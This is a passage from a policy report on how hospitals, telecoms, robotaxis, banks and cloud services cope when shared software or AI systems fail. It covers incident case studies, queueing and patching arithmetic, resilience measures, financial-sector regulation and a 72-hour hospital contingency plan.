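Tully and colleagues were already scanning hospital networks from outside to detect ransomware attacks, so they had two weeks of baseline data when the faulty update arrived. They studied hospitals that use records software from Epic, the largest US supplier. Every three hours, they counted how many of each hospital's internet addresses responded, and they recorded a disruption when the count differed from that hospital's normal count by at least two standard deviations. Every two and a half hours, they also tested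 the connections that other programs use to read patient records.

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Hospitals with data | 2,232 |
| Hospitals with a disruption | 759 (34%) |
| Found only by counting addresses | 460 |
| Found only by testing record connections | 206 |
| Found by both methods | 93 |
| Disrupted services | 1,098 |
| Services that directly affected patient care | 239 (22%) |
| Services that affected hospital operations, such as staff schedules | 169 (15%) |

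The disrupted patient services included fetal monitoring, access to medical images and staff portals for viewing records. The remaining services were mostly for research, for things like donation pages, or for purposes the researchers could not identify.

About 58% of the outages in the address scans ended within six hours, and about 8% lasted more than two days. The record connections had a median downtime of 5.1 hours. Hospitals use downtime procedures for much longer after a ransomware attack, more than 24 days on average according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a viewpoint article on the CrowdStrike incident. CrowdStrike's error had not destroyed any data, and nobody was trying to stop the repairs.

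An external scan can't establish whether a nurse could open a patient's chart. A hospital may have kept its records running internally while its internet connection was down, or lost its bedside computers while its public servers responded normally. A threshold of two standard deviations will also flag some hospitals on an ordinary day. The study shows how far the failure reached, but it did not measure harm to patients or test why some hospitals recovered sooner, so it can't identify which kind of hospital coped best.

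### Optus and the emergency calls

If a mobile phone's own network is unavailable, the phone can make emergency calls on a competitor's network, even if the customer has no contract there. In Australia, this should have protected customers of Optus, one of the country's three main mobile networks, when they dialed the emergency number, 000.

On September 18, 2025, a firewall upgrade at Optus blocked emergency calls in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and a small part of New South Wales for about 14 hours. Ordinary calls still worked. Optus's masts were still transmitting, so many phones kept trying Optus instead of switching to another network. An independent review by Kerry Schott, a former senior public servant, found that 455 of 605 emergency calls failed.

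Optus took most of the day to notice the fault because ordinary calls still worked. Its alarms did not detect it, and call-center staff did not pass on early complaints from customers. Optus initially linked three deaths to the outage. Police later said the outage was unlikely to have contributed to one of them, a baby's death, because a relative had immediately called from another phone.

Competing networks had working masts covering many of the same streets and could have carried the calls. Polycentric theory predicts this kind of backup, but phones could use it only after recognizing that Optus had failed. A complete shutdown might have caused less harm to people who needed an ambulance, because their phones could have detected it more easily. Likewise, a water utility's staff might quickly switch to manual control if an AI controller stopped, but continue to trust one that kept running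 and gave wrong commands.

Optus had already had this problem in November 2023, when more than 2,000 people could not reach emergency services during a nationwide outage, partly because some masts kept transmitting.

### Driverless taxis at dark traffic lights

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, Fortune reported. Many traffic lights went dark, and police officers directed traffic at some intersections. The city's light rail and the regional train system had to reduce service. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had about 1,000 driverless taxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. Many stopped in intersections and traffic lanes with their hazard lights blinking.

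Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers do. In unclear situations, a car sends a request to a remote worker, who gives guidance but does not drive it. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* quotes the company's explanation from three days later. The cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sometimes requested confirmation, and the sudden rise in requests created a backlog. San Francisco has far fewer than 7,000 traffic signals, so Waymo must have counted crossings rather than distinct signals. It did not report how many cars got stuck, so it is impossible to calculate how often they failed.

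In an invented example of how such a queue can grow, a company has 1,000 cars and 15 remote workers. Each worker takes half a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 30 a minute. On an ordinary evening, a moving car asks for help once every 50 minutes, or about 20 requests a minute for the whole fleet. In a blackout, each moving car asks once every 20 minutes, so the fleet starts making 50 requests a minute.

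| | Ordinary evening | Blackout | Blackout, with cars blocking one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests the workers can answer per minute | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Cars stopped and waiting for an answer | About 10 | About 400 | About 700 |
| Average wait | Half a minute | 13 minutes | 47 minutes |

In the first minute of the blackout, 20 more requests arrive than the workers can answer. The queue stops growing at about 400 cars, because the 600 still moving make only 30 requests a minute, which is as many as the workers can answer. In the last column, each answer takes twice as long because workers first have to clear other cars out of the way, and 700 cars end up stuck. With 30 workers instead of 15 and no blocking, there would be hardly any queue. A small shortage of staff can therefore stop much of the fleet even if every car follows its instructions.

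Smith, a law professor who specializes in automated driving, saw pictures of Waymo cars blocking one another. He suggested that the company might need to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if its system treats each car separately. He and other experts also considered whether the blackout had disabled the mobile networks that connect cars to remote workers. Waymo's explanation did not mention a network failure, but both problems could have occurred.

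Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving vehicles, called the disruption to Waymo's service an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. He told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars had trouble. Waymo suspended service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called Waymo's chief executive after hearing that its cars were blocking emergency vehicles, and that the company complied with his request to remove the cars. Waymo said that it had worked closely with city officials throughout and that most passengers had finished their trips before the cars pulled over or returned to depots.

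Koopman's criticism fits Waymo's account of a backlog. An operator that knows how many requests its staff can answer can take cars off the road before a queue forms. Human taxi drivers also have an advantage because each one decides alone whether to cross. Waymo's cars shared one group of remote workers, so a large blackout could make them all need help at once.

Waymo said it would give its cars information about power outages so they could cross dark signals with less help. This would shorten the queue, but the cars would also make more decisions without a human check. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the service, said it was looking into the stoppages. A state law passed in 2024, before the blackout, took effect in July 2026. It lets emergency officials order driverless fleets to leave or avoid an area, and companies must pass the order to their cars within two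 minutes. Cars stuck behind one another might be unable to obey. Smith points out that local officials often know most about such problems but have the least power over driverless cars.

### Six days in November 2026

Several large organizations in the United States had outages between November 12 and 17, 2026. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) dates four of them, and *Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026) adds a delay at United Airlines.

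| Date | What failed | Duration | Stated cause | Evidence for the cause | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 12 | Microsoft's email and office services | Nearly 24 hours | A hidden Windows defect, exposed by heavy load | Detailed, but from Microsoft alone | Traffic moved automatically to other servers, which did not prevent the outage |
| November 13 | Air traffic control network | Nearly five hours | A badly installed or incompatible router | Strong on where it began, disputed on who was at fault | Radios and radars that still worked, and a halt to departures |
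| November 16 | Some services at JPMorgan Chase | Until that evening | A software bug, according to the bank | The bank's statement; a senator's office blamed a patch | Other banks' own services and the Zelle payment network |
| November 16 | A United Airlines system | About 90 minutes of delays | An internal system outage | Weak, with no technical explanation | Planes waited at the airport |
| November 17 | The National Security Agency's (NSA) classified network | Not disclosed | A faulty patch | Weak, from second-hand accounts | Not disclosed |

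Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes a defect in the servers that direct traffic to its email service. When North American demand peaked, planned maintenance had reduced capacity and traffic from the Teams messaging program had moved to these servers. Microsoft said its system could normally handle this combination, but that the defect made the servers stop responding. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026) reported that a preliminary review had also named an earlier software fix, which Microsoft had begun to install more than three months before with no visible harm.

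Microsoft's system then moved traffic away from the failing servers. Such rerouting usually helps, but it can spread a failure. If ten servers each run at 85% of capacity and two fail, the other eight must each run at 106% to take over their work. The outage lasted just under a day for some customers (Redmond, 2026, *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*).

A JPMorgan spokesman blamed the delays on a bug in a system on the bank's own premises. *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) reported that customers of several banks had trouble, but that the problems seemed limited to Chase and transactions with it. Zelle's operator said its network was fully operational. JPMorgan said that customers could still reach their accounts and money, and that processing returned to normal by Monday evening, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan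 Says Software Fault No Longer Delays Transactions* (2026). Some customers nevertheless saw a message that services were unavailable.

### The router in Arkansas

Of the five outages, the air traffic outage has the best-documented trigger. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays a contractor, L3Harris, to run the network that carries radar data and radio conversations between its facilities. L3Harris was replacing old copper lines with optical fiber, which required new routers, the devices that direct data across a network.

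Technicians failed to install a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, in October and returned on November 13. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress that the new fiber line had a fault the technician did not know about. The technician forced the installation through, and signals flooded the network over a backup copper line, according to Associated Press' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026).

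The network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which overwhelmed old equipment. Radio and radar became unstable at 17 of the 22 centers that direct planes between airports, and the trouble spread to some facilities that handle planes near airports. The problem began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* describes the order to keep planes on the ground as a precaution. Departures resumed at 8:15 p.m., after L3Harris blocked network traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. L3Harris had done similar work there three weeks earlier.

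Ryan (2026), in *Data Surge Linked to Nationwide FAA Outage*, reported that some frequencies and radars still worked, so controllers could track and talk to the roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air. Those planes landed safely, according to reports cited by Scribner (2026), in *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop*. The FAA also has backup radios, and controllers can usually switch to them within a minute in a typical outage, but this outage affected 17 centers at once. Stopping departures gave controllers fewer planes to handle with their remaining equipment, much as the Texas grid operator cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid. The FAA counted 12,462 canceled flights but said the ground stop did not directly cause all of them.

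The organizations involved disagree about the cause. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reported that L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of routers, made worse by the change from copper to fiber, and asked the manufacturer for new software. The manufacturer said its router had worked as the installer configured it. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed L3Harris for the configuration and for poor monitoring, but admitted the government should have supervised its contractor better. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reported that Duffy's department had asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris. The company welcomed the investigation and denied withholding its network logs.

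Ryan (2026) reported in *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* that Senator Maria Cantwell asked why this installation had disrupted the whole network after 68 others had gone smoothly. Those 68 were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If each installation had a 1-in-50 chance of failing, the chance of 68 successes in a row would still be about 25%. The outcome also depended on conditions at each site, and El Dorado had a bad fiber line.

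By Bedford's account, the backup copper line helped spread the failure. This fits Perrow's and Sagan's warnings about backups that stay connected to the system they protect. The FAA later switched off the broadcasting function on more than 60 similar routers, which removed a shared weakness without replacing the equipment.

None of these explanations involves AI or an urgent security patch. The ground stop therefore belongs with failures of maintenance and supervision, even though it happened in the same week as outages that officials linked to AI.

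### Patching under pressure

AI models now find software flaws much faster than people did, which helps both defenders and attackers. The security company Qualys counted more than 1,200 flaws that Microsoft addressed in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier (The Straits Times, *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, 2026). Every fix changes software that other programs depend on. Yuval Itzchakov, of the security company A Security, said emergency patches often go into core systems within hours, without full testing.

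A spokesperson for the office of Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, linked the NSA and bank outages to botched patches, according to Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, describes a *Washington Sun* report in which three unnamed people said that bank executives and the NSA had told Congress the same thing. Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, reported that the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, also blamed AI-related security patching for recent banking problems.

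These accounts may not be independent, because Warner's staff and the newspaper's sources could have heard the same briefing. Moynihan's public statement is stronger evidence for banks in general, but the November 16 trouble did not seem to begin at Bank of America. JPMorgan mentioned a bug but not a patch. A patch could have introduced the bug, but the bank did not confirm this. The only public accounts about the NSA are second-hand.

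Installing more patches can cause more failures even if each patch is as safe as before. If each patch has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking something important, an organization that installs 60 in a month has about a 6% chance of at least one such failure. With 1,200 patches, the chance is about 70%, or 91% if rushed testing doubles the risk of each patch. These numbers are invented, and few organizations would need all 1,200 of Microsoft's fixes, but many also have to patch software from other suppliers.

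Two banks that run different software from different companies can still have outages in the same week, because AI tools find flaws in both products and both banks rush to patch them. Using different software protects them from a single faulty file, as it protected Southwest from CrowdStrike's, but they can still have too little time to test the patches. Smaller organizations may also have to compete with large banks for the specialists who do this work. Forlini reported that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to work on such flaws alongside 3,000 employees.

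Delaying patches has risks too. Journalist Nicole Perlroth, whom McAfee quotes, wrote that the average time before attackers exploit a flaw had fallen to minus seven days, meaning that attacks on exploited flaws now start, on average, a week before defenders would begin the count. However, of about 100,000 flaws that researchers disclosed in 2026, attackers were known to have used 1,363, or 1.4%, according to Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck. That suggests many patches could wait for proper tests, if organizations could tell which ones. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compared patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse. He expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as organizations fix the underlying problems.

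### Was the cluster a coincidence?

US officials said the November outages were separate events. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that there was no sign so far that they were related, The Straits Times reported. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he was 98% certain that no cyberattack was involved, according to *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026). The phrase "lumpy coincidence" came to describe this view, but *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) quotes it from the magazine writer John Herrman, not an official. Herrman also expected such outages to become routine.

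The evidence that the outages were not attacks is stronger than the evidence that they were unrelated. No company or agency involved called its outage an attack. If hurried patching caused both the bank and NSA outages, the pressure to patch quickly would connect them even if no fault spread from one to the other. Mullin himself spoke of new technology overwhelming very old computer systems, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that companies' patching was sometimes causing short disruptions.

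It is harder to judge whether the number of outages was unusual. Large organizations also have outages in ordinary weeks, and reporters are probably more likely to notice a 90-minute airline delay just after a nationwide halt to flights. The known causes are not all connected. In *Trust, but prepare*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) also distinguish the upgrade of old air traffic equipment from hurried repairs of flaws that AI had found. The best interpretation for now is that some outages were unconnected and that pressure to patch flaws quickly may have made others more likely. VandeHei and Allen suggest keeping some cash at home, which would help whether or not the outages were connected.

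### When cloud and AI services stop

Many organizations rent computing from a few cloud companies, so an outage at one company can disrupt otherwise unrelated organizations. On October 20, 2025, two automated programs at Amazon Web Services interfered with each other and erased the internet address of an important database service in Virginia. Payment apps, social networks and some British banks and government websites had trouble, and full recovery took about 15 hours. Engineers had to restore the address by hand because the automation could not fix the error.

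An outage at Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, came closer to a failure of an AI-dependent service. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to tell human visitors from automated ones, and regularly sends its servers a file listing the features the model examines. On November 18, 2025, a database change doubled the size of this file. The larger file exceeded a limit in the software, which crashed on servers around the world. Many users lost access to services including ChatGPT and the social network X. The fault was in the system that supplied the model with data, not in the model's judgment, and it stopped websites whose owners may not have known they depended on that system.

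In December 2024, OpenAI installed a new monitoring tool that overloaded the software managing its servers. ChatGPT was down for hours, partly because the overload also kept engineers from reaching the controls they needed to remove the tool.

Researchers have measured the effect of losing AI tools in only a few settings. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 because of a regulator's order, and David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers there with others in Europe. Their first analysis, of about 8,000 programmers, found that output in Italy fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered. Their later analysis, of more than 36,000 programmers, found that less experienced ones briefly produced more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The results changed between the two analyses,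 which is a reason not to rely on the first estimate.

Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao studied ChatGPT outages and found that stock trading fell while the service was down, especially in companies with recent news. This suggests that some investors were using ChatGPT to interpret the news, although trading less for a few hours may not harm them.

Neither study measured whether an essential service continued. The people studied could postpone their work, search the web or switch to another tool, and programmers in Italy could also bypass the block. A hospital or water utility that had built a model into its procedures might have none of these options, and its staff would also face the loss of skill found in the simulator experiments.

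## What the evidence implies for resilience planning

No study has followed hospitals or water utilities through several days without the AI they rely on, so planners have to draw lessons from hurricanes, blackouts and collapsed states. Some of those lessons apply to an AI failure better than others.

### How an AI failure would differ from a disaster

After a software failure, the pipes, wires and buildings would probably be intact. Puerto Rico's utility took 11 months to reconnect everyone after Hurricane Maria, while Ukrainian crews restored power within hours in 2015 because the attack had not damaged the lines. Intact equipment strengthens the case for dispersed institutions, since people on site can use it to restart a service. But the supplier usually has to repair the software, and one good fix can serve every customer.

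After a hurricane, most of a country can still send help, but that might not be true after a fault in a widely shared model. Of all the differences between the two kinds of disaster, this one most weakens the case for dispersed institutions, because help from neighbors is a large part of what they offer. A city therefore needs to have its supplies and services for the first few days in place beforehand.

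The fault that disables a system may also disable the tools engineers need to repair it. In 2024, a CrowdStrike update crashed servers where some organizations had stored their recovery keys. If technicians in ten cities all use the same AI assistant to diagnose problems, they could lose access to it at the same time or get the same wrong diagnosis. Few small utilities can afford a second set of tools, which favors a shared repair team with separate tools.

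A model may also give wrong answers instead of stopping. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, calls this silent degradation and gives the example of a lender that starts serving a new group of customers. Its credit model still scores every application on time, but the scores become less and less accurate. A firm that measures failure only by hours of downtime would never detect this. Shelby proposes that firms monitor the accuracy of a model's output and decide in advance how inaccurate the output can get before they treat the service as failed.

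Small organizations are poorly placed to detect silent errors alone. Suppose a model's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%. A hospital that uses it for 50 cases a week will see one extra error, which looks like bad luck, but a body that collects reports from 40 such hospitals will see 40 extra errors. But only someone at the waterworks can notice that a tank the model classifies as full is empty. Detecting silent errors therefore takes local observers who report to a central body.

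Attackers, unlike storms, can adapt to the backups a city puts in place. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, writes that state-backed groups are already mapping the control systems of industrial sites. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security for such sites, and so has a commercial interest in the warning. Dispersed institutions have an advantage because systems that differ from one another are harder to attack, but small operators tend to have weak defenses. The Institute for Security and Technology, in its *Fragile Foundations Sprint*, a project on life-safety services with little money for cybersecurity, considers small operators especially attractive to politically motivated attackers.

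Finally, there may be nobody left who remembers how to do the work by hand. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually replace workers, which would leave fewer people able to step in. This weakens the case for dispersed institutions, because giving local staff authority helps little if they lack the skills to use it. Planners can do more about this difference than about the others, by paying people to practice.

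### Severe disruption and permanent catastrophe

In their October 2026 failure-mode analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki separate severe but recoverable disasters from three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilization can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Some other writing on AI risk moves quickly from failed infrastructure to the end of civilization.

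A disaster ends in one of these outcomes only if harm spreads widely, people fail to stop it, and their means of preservation or recovery also fail. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step needs its own evidence, and they do not estimate a probability for the whole sequence. A week without water in ten cities would be a severe disruption and could kill many people. The disruption would be permanent only if something also prevented the cities from ever restoring the supply.

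The historical cases give some reason to expect recovery. Somalis managed for two decades without a central government, but they received money from abroad that a worldwide failure might cut off. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both prevention and recovery, so losing them could weaken both.

People could permanently lose influence without a sudden disaster if they handed over more and more decisions to AI until they had no realistic way to take them back. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It points out that people can lose control at one level and keep it at another, and that disruption can cause the loss even if no AI gains control. A hospital without its scheduling software has lost control of its appointments but can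 still decide whom to treat first.

Planning for a three-day outage is therefore worthwhile whatever one believes about the risk of extinction. It also keeps some manual skills and alternative suppliers in place, which would make it easier to take decisions back from AI. But a successful drill at a waterworks is very weak evidence that humanity could recover from a global catastrophe.

### Eight measures and how they fail

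The table compares eight measures, with the best evidence for each from the cases described earlier.

| Measure | How it helps | Main cost | Best evidence | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied suppliers and models | One flaw disables fewer organizations | More training, contracts and spare parts | Southwest, which didn't run CrowdStrike's software on Windows, kept flying in July 2024 | The products share a cloud service or make the same mistakes |
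| Staged updates | A bad update reaches a few machines first | Slower security fixes | CrowdStrike's faulty file bypassed the delays that customers had chosen | The flaw stays hidden during the trial |
| Practiced manual fallback | People run the service by hand | Staff time and hand controls | Ukrainian crews restored power in one to six hours in 2015 | Trained people leave, or tire after several days |
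| Local authority to act | People on site don't wait for permission | Some wrong or conflicting decisions | Coast Guard crews in Hurricane Katrina | Staff lack equipment, or push work onto neighbors |
| Ability to run in isolation | A site keeps working without its outside links | Duplicate equipment | Ukraine's grid ran alone for three weeks in 2022 | The site still needs something outside, such as a login server |
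| Offline payments | Stores accept cash, or cards that settle later | Unpaid and fraudulent purchases | Cash sales continued in Spain's 2025 blackout | People have no cash, or card terminals lose power |
| Stocks | Supplies last until deliveries resume | Storage, and goods that expire | The Portuguese phone network with the largest batteries lost the fewest customers | An earlier emergency has used them up |
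| Mutual-aid agreements | Peers lend staff and equipment on agreed terms | Joint exercises and paperwork | US states sent about 66,000 people in 2005 | The same fault has hit the lenders |

The evidence is strongest for stockpiles, local decision-making authority and manual fallback, which organizations have used in several kinds of real emergencies. It is weakest for buying different AI models, which often make the same mistakes.

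Staged updates work well against flaws that show up immediately. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of the affected computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, provided the company noticed before continuing. A flaw that appears only in unusual conditions is much harder to catch. If a certain kind of cold snap comes once every five years, a two-week trial has less than a 1% chance of including one. Engineers could test the model on records of past cold snaps before releasing it, although this will not find problems that have never occurred.

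Chin and colleagues divide control into sensing, deciding and intervening, so a quick test of a manual fallback is whether it covers all three. A water operator has to know how full the tank is, which valve to change and how to turn it. A utility that only practices turning valves may discover in an emergency that staff can read the tank level only on a screen that has stopped working.

In an offline card payment, the chip and the terminal approve a purchase up to a set limit without contacting the bank, and the store sends the record once the connection returns. If the customer's account turns out to be empty, someone else has to cover the purchase. For example, if a city's stores accepted 20,000 offline purchases a day, averaging $40, and 1% were never paid for, the loss would be $8,000 a day. That is a small price for letting people buy food, but the loss could grow quickly in a long outage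 if people learned that nobody was checking balances.

Shelby suggests ranking AI dependencies by how critical they are and how hard they would be to replace, then spending on the highest-ranked first. By this ranking, a hospital should protect the system that checks drug doses before the one that drafts letters.

### What rules and plans require in December 2026

Financial firms face some of the most detailed rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554*), which has applied since January 2025, requires them to document how they back up and restore their systems. For technology that supports critical functions, it also requires exit strategies that account for the supplier's possible failure.

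DORA also extends to suppliers. The European Supervisory Authorities (2025), which cover banking, insurance and securities, used firms' registers of contracts to identify the critical suppliers. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) says the resulting list has 19 companies, including cloud, data center and network providers. According to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*, about 30 supervisors were to start overseeing them in 2026, fewer than two per company.

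The first DORA incident figures are moderately encouraging. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026) reports 3,383 major incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per firm. Nearly a third began with a third party, and two-thirds caused customers little or no disruption, according to GRC Report's *DORA's First Incident Report Reveals a Financial System Tied Together*. But a year of mostly separate incidents can't show how firms would cope if one supplier's failure hit all of them at once. The total may also count a single supplier's outage several times, if each affected firm reported it.

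Britain's regime for critical third parties has a similar aim. According to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*, these suppliers must manage risks to the services the financial system depends on and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury had named nine companies by November 17. The first four were the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. One of the later five, the payments company Form3, runs its services on several clouds at once. This should protect payments if one cloud stops, but not if Form3's own software fails on all of them.

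None of the nine is mainly a developer of AI models, although Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell access to models through their clouds. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee had urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The absence of AI developers matters because 53% of British financial firms' high-materiality systems now use AI from outside suppliers, according to an official survey reported in Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). The regulators also haven't settled who pays for the oversight, and their consultation runs until January 19, 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

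Many suppliers serve both markets, and British and EU regulators agreed in January 2026 to coordinate their oversight, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). Neither regime covers hospitals or waterworks.

These resilience rules address a different problem from most AI regulation. Shelby points out that a bank can be unable to operate without a model even when the model is accurate, fair and well documented, as laws such as the EU's AI Act intend. The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems also do not begin until December 2027, while banks already have to keep their services running.

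In the United States, the main guidance on AI in industrial control is voluntary, and operators face no penalty for ignoring it. CISA and agencies from allied countries published the guidance in December 2025. It advises operators to use AI only where the benefit justifies the risk, keep people responsible for safety decisions, and make sure that a plant can fall back on other controls if the AI fails.

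Several groups want the government to go further. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that existing rules do not manage the risks of AI infrastructure as a whole and that the government should name it a critical infrastructure sector (ARI, 2026). The group wants CISA to lead the sector's security, but SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) notes that other departments already have large roles in AI policy. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report the OT Cyber Coalition published on November 17 after roundtables with nearly 70 participants, makes 18 recommendations. Some of these would increase security companies' sales if Congress adopted them.

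The Carnegie agenda of December 3, 2026, addresses both governments and companies but has no legal force. Pendleton and colleagues compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems they still have. They argue that investment in AI is now large enough to cover the cost of resilience, and that changes will become much more expensive once operators have built their plants around particular models. In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky, one of the agenda's three authors, calls for stress tests of the infrastructure behind AI to check whether one failed component can bring down others.

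Finland and Sweden prepare for loss of supply from any cause, including war. Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency keeps reserves of grain, fuel and medical goods, and the law requires drug companies to hold several months' supply of certain medicines. Finnish authorities advise households to be able to manage alone for 72 hours, and Swedish authorities advise a week. Sweden's central bank agreed with banks and retailers that, by a target date of July 1, 2026, people should be able to buy food, medicine and fuel by card during an interruption of up to seven days.

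Stockpiling systems don't require anyone to predict what will fail, but they are expensive. Finland had masks in storage when Covid-19 arrived, but many were past their expiry dates. Most of what these systems store is also physical, and they cannot supply a working hospital records system or nurses who know how to manage without one.

### Measuring readiness

To judge whether such preparations are enough, a government needs a way to measure them. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes three kinds of indicators. Vulnerability covers conditions that expose a country to harm, such as its reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers its means of responding right after a shock, and adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures such as training and security standards.

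A trial of the framework on Australia found weaknesses in areas such as medical stockpiles. It could not determine whether the country was resilient enough, because there was no agreed standard to compare it with. It also found no cybersecurity index detailed enough to use. The trial covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so it did not test how well Australians would manage if a shared AI service stopped.

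National indicators could also overstate a country's resilience. A country may have many security specialists and good laws while all its hospitals rely on one records company. A more direct measure would be the share of hospitals and utilities that have run for a day without outside software, and how much of their normal service they delivered. This data would be expensive to collect, and managers might choose an easy day for the test.

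### Central standards and local discretion

Supporters of central standards can point out that one city has little reason to pay for independence that mainly helps its neighbors. A national regulator can also make a large cloud company explain its failures, which a small utility can't do. International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* quotes Nikhil Rathi, head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, making a similar argument about providers that serve thousands of firms.

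Supporters of local discretion can answer that a detailed standard may create the uniformity that planners should fear. If only two products pass certification, every utility will buy one of them. Central rules also work only if someone can apply them. The Payne Institute's *Managing the AI Future* argues that AI governance can look sound on paper while relying on staff, infrastructure and administrative routines that fail first under stress.

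Regulators can avoid part of this conflict by setting the required result and leaving the method to local organizations. A national rule might require every city to be able to supply drinking water for three days without outside software, but let one city use hand valves and another a separate control system. A central body still has to check which suppliers the cities share, because no city can see that on its own. A few technical details, such as radio frequencies and hose fittings, must be uniform for mutual aid to work.

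The right amount of discretion also depends on the task. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI in infrastructure should have limited autonomy because cascading failures can create situations its designers didn't train it to handle. They match four kinds of human oversight to sectors based on how complex and risky the task is and how severe a mistake would be.

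The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma over timing, in which acting too early can lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for firm evidence can leave people exposed. This favors starting with measures that are easy to reverse. A city that trains its pump crew and never needs the training loses some staff time, but a city that installs the wrong control system may have to keep it for 20 years.

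### AI as a repair tool

AI could also make infrastructure more resilient. McKinsey's *Stable, secure, and scalable* describes systems that fix common faults on their own, so people step in only when something new goes wrong. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that the US government help find and patch flaws, and that Congress fund the work at places such as local utilities. A town with one technician might benefit most, since AI could give it skills it can't afford to hire.

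But Bainbridge's warning about lost practice applies to repairs too, since the technician would seldom fix an ordinary fault. The town would also depend on AI both to run the pumps and to repair them. If the two jobs used the same model or cloud service, a single failure could disable both. McKinsey sells advice on adopting such technology, so its account probably leans toward the benefits.

Both arguments allow the town to use AI for repairs, provided it can manage when the AI is unavailable. The technician could fix some ordinary faults by hand each month and keep printed instructions for a restart. A repair model on a separate machine in the building would keep working during an internet outage, but it might make the same mistakes as the model it is meant to fix. Using AI for repairs probably helps most with security patches, because attackers will use AI whether or not defenders do. The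 benefit is less certain for pumps, which crews can often restart by hand.

### A hospital plan for 72 hours

Suppose a 300-bed hospital in a mid-sized city loses its shared AI and cloud services for 72 hours. Patient records, scheduling, drug-dose checks and internet phones stop. Power and water still work, but the city's other hospitals have lost the same services, so ambulances cannot simply take patients elsewhere. These numbers are invented, but a real hospital could substitute its own.

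| Time | Main danger | What staff do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | Nurses don't know who needs which drug | Print the last saved summaries and switch to radios | Duty manager, without asking executives |
| Hours 1 to 8 | Orders and test results go astray | Use numbered paper forms and runners; pharmacists check doses by hand | Heads of pharmacy and laboratory |
| Hours 8 to 24 | Too many patients for the staff | Stop planned admissions and speed up discharges | Senior doctor on duty |
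| Days 2 and 3 | Fatigue, and neighboring hospitals closing the same service | Rotate staff and agree which hospital takes strokes and trauma | Regional coordinator, by radio |
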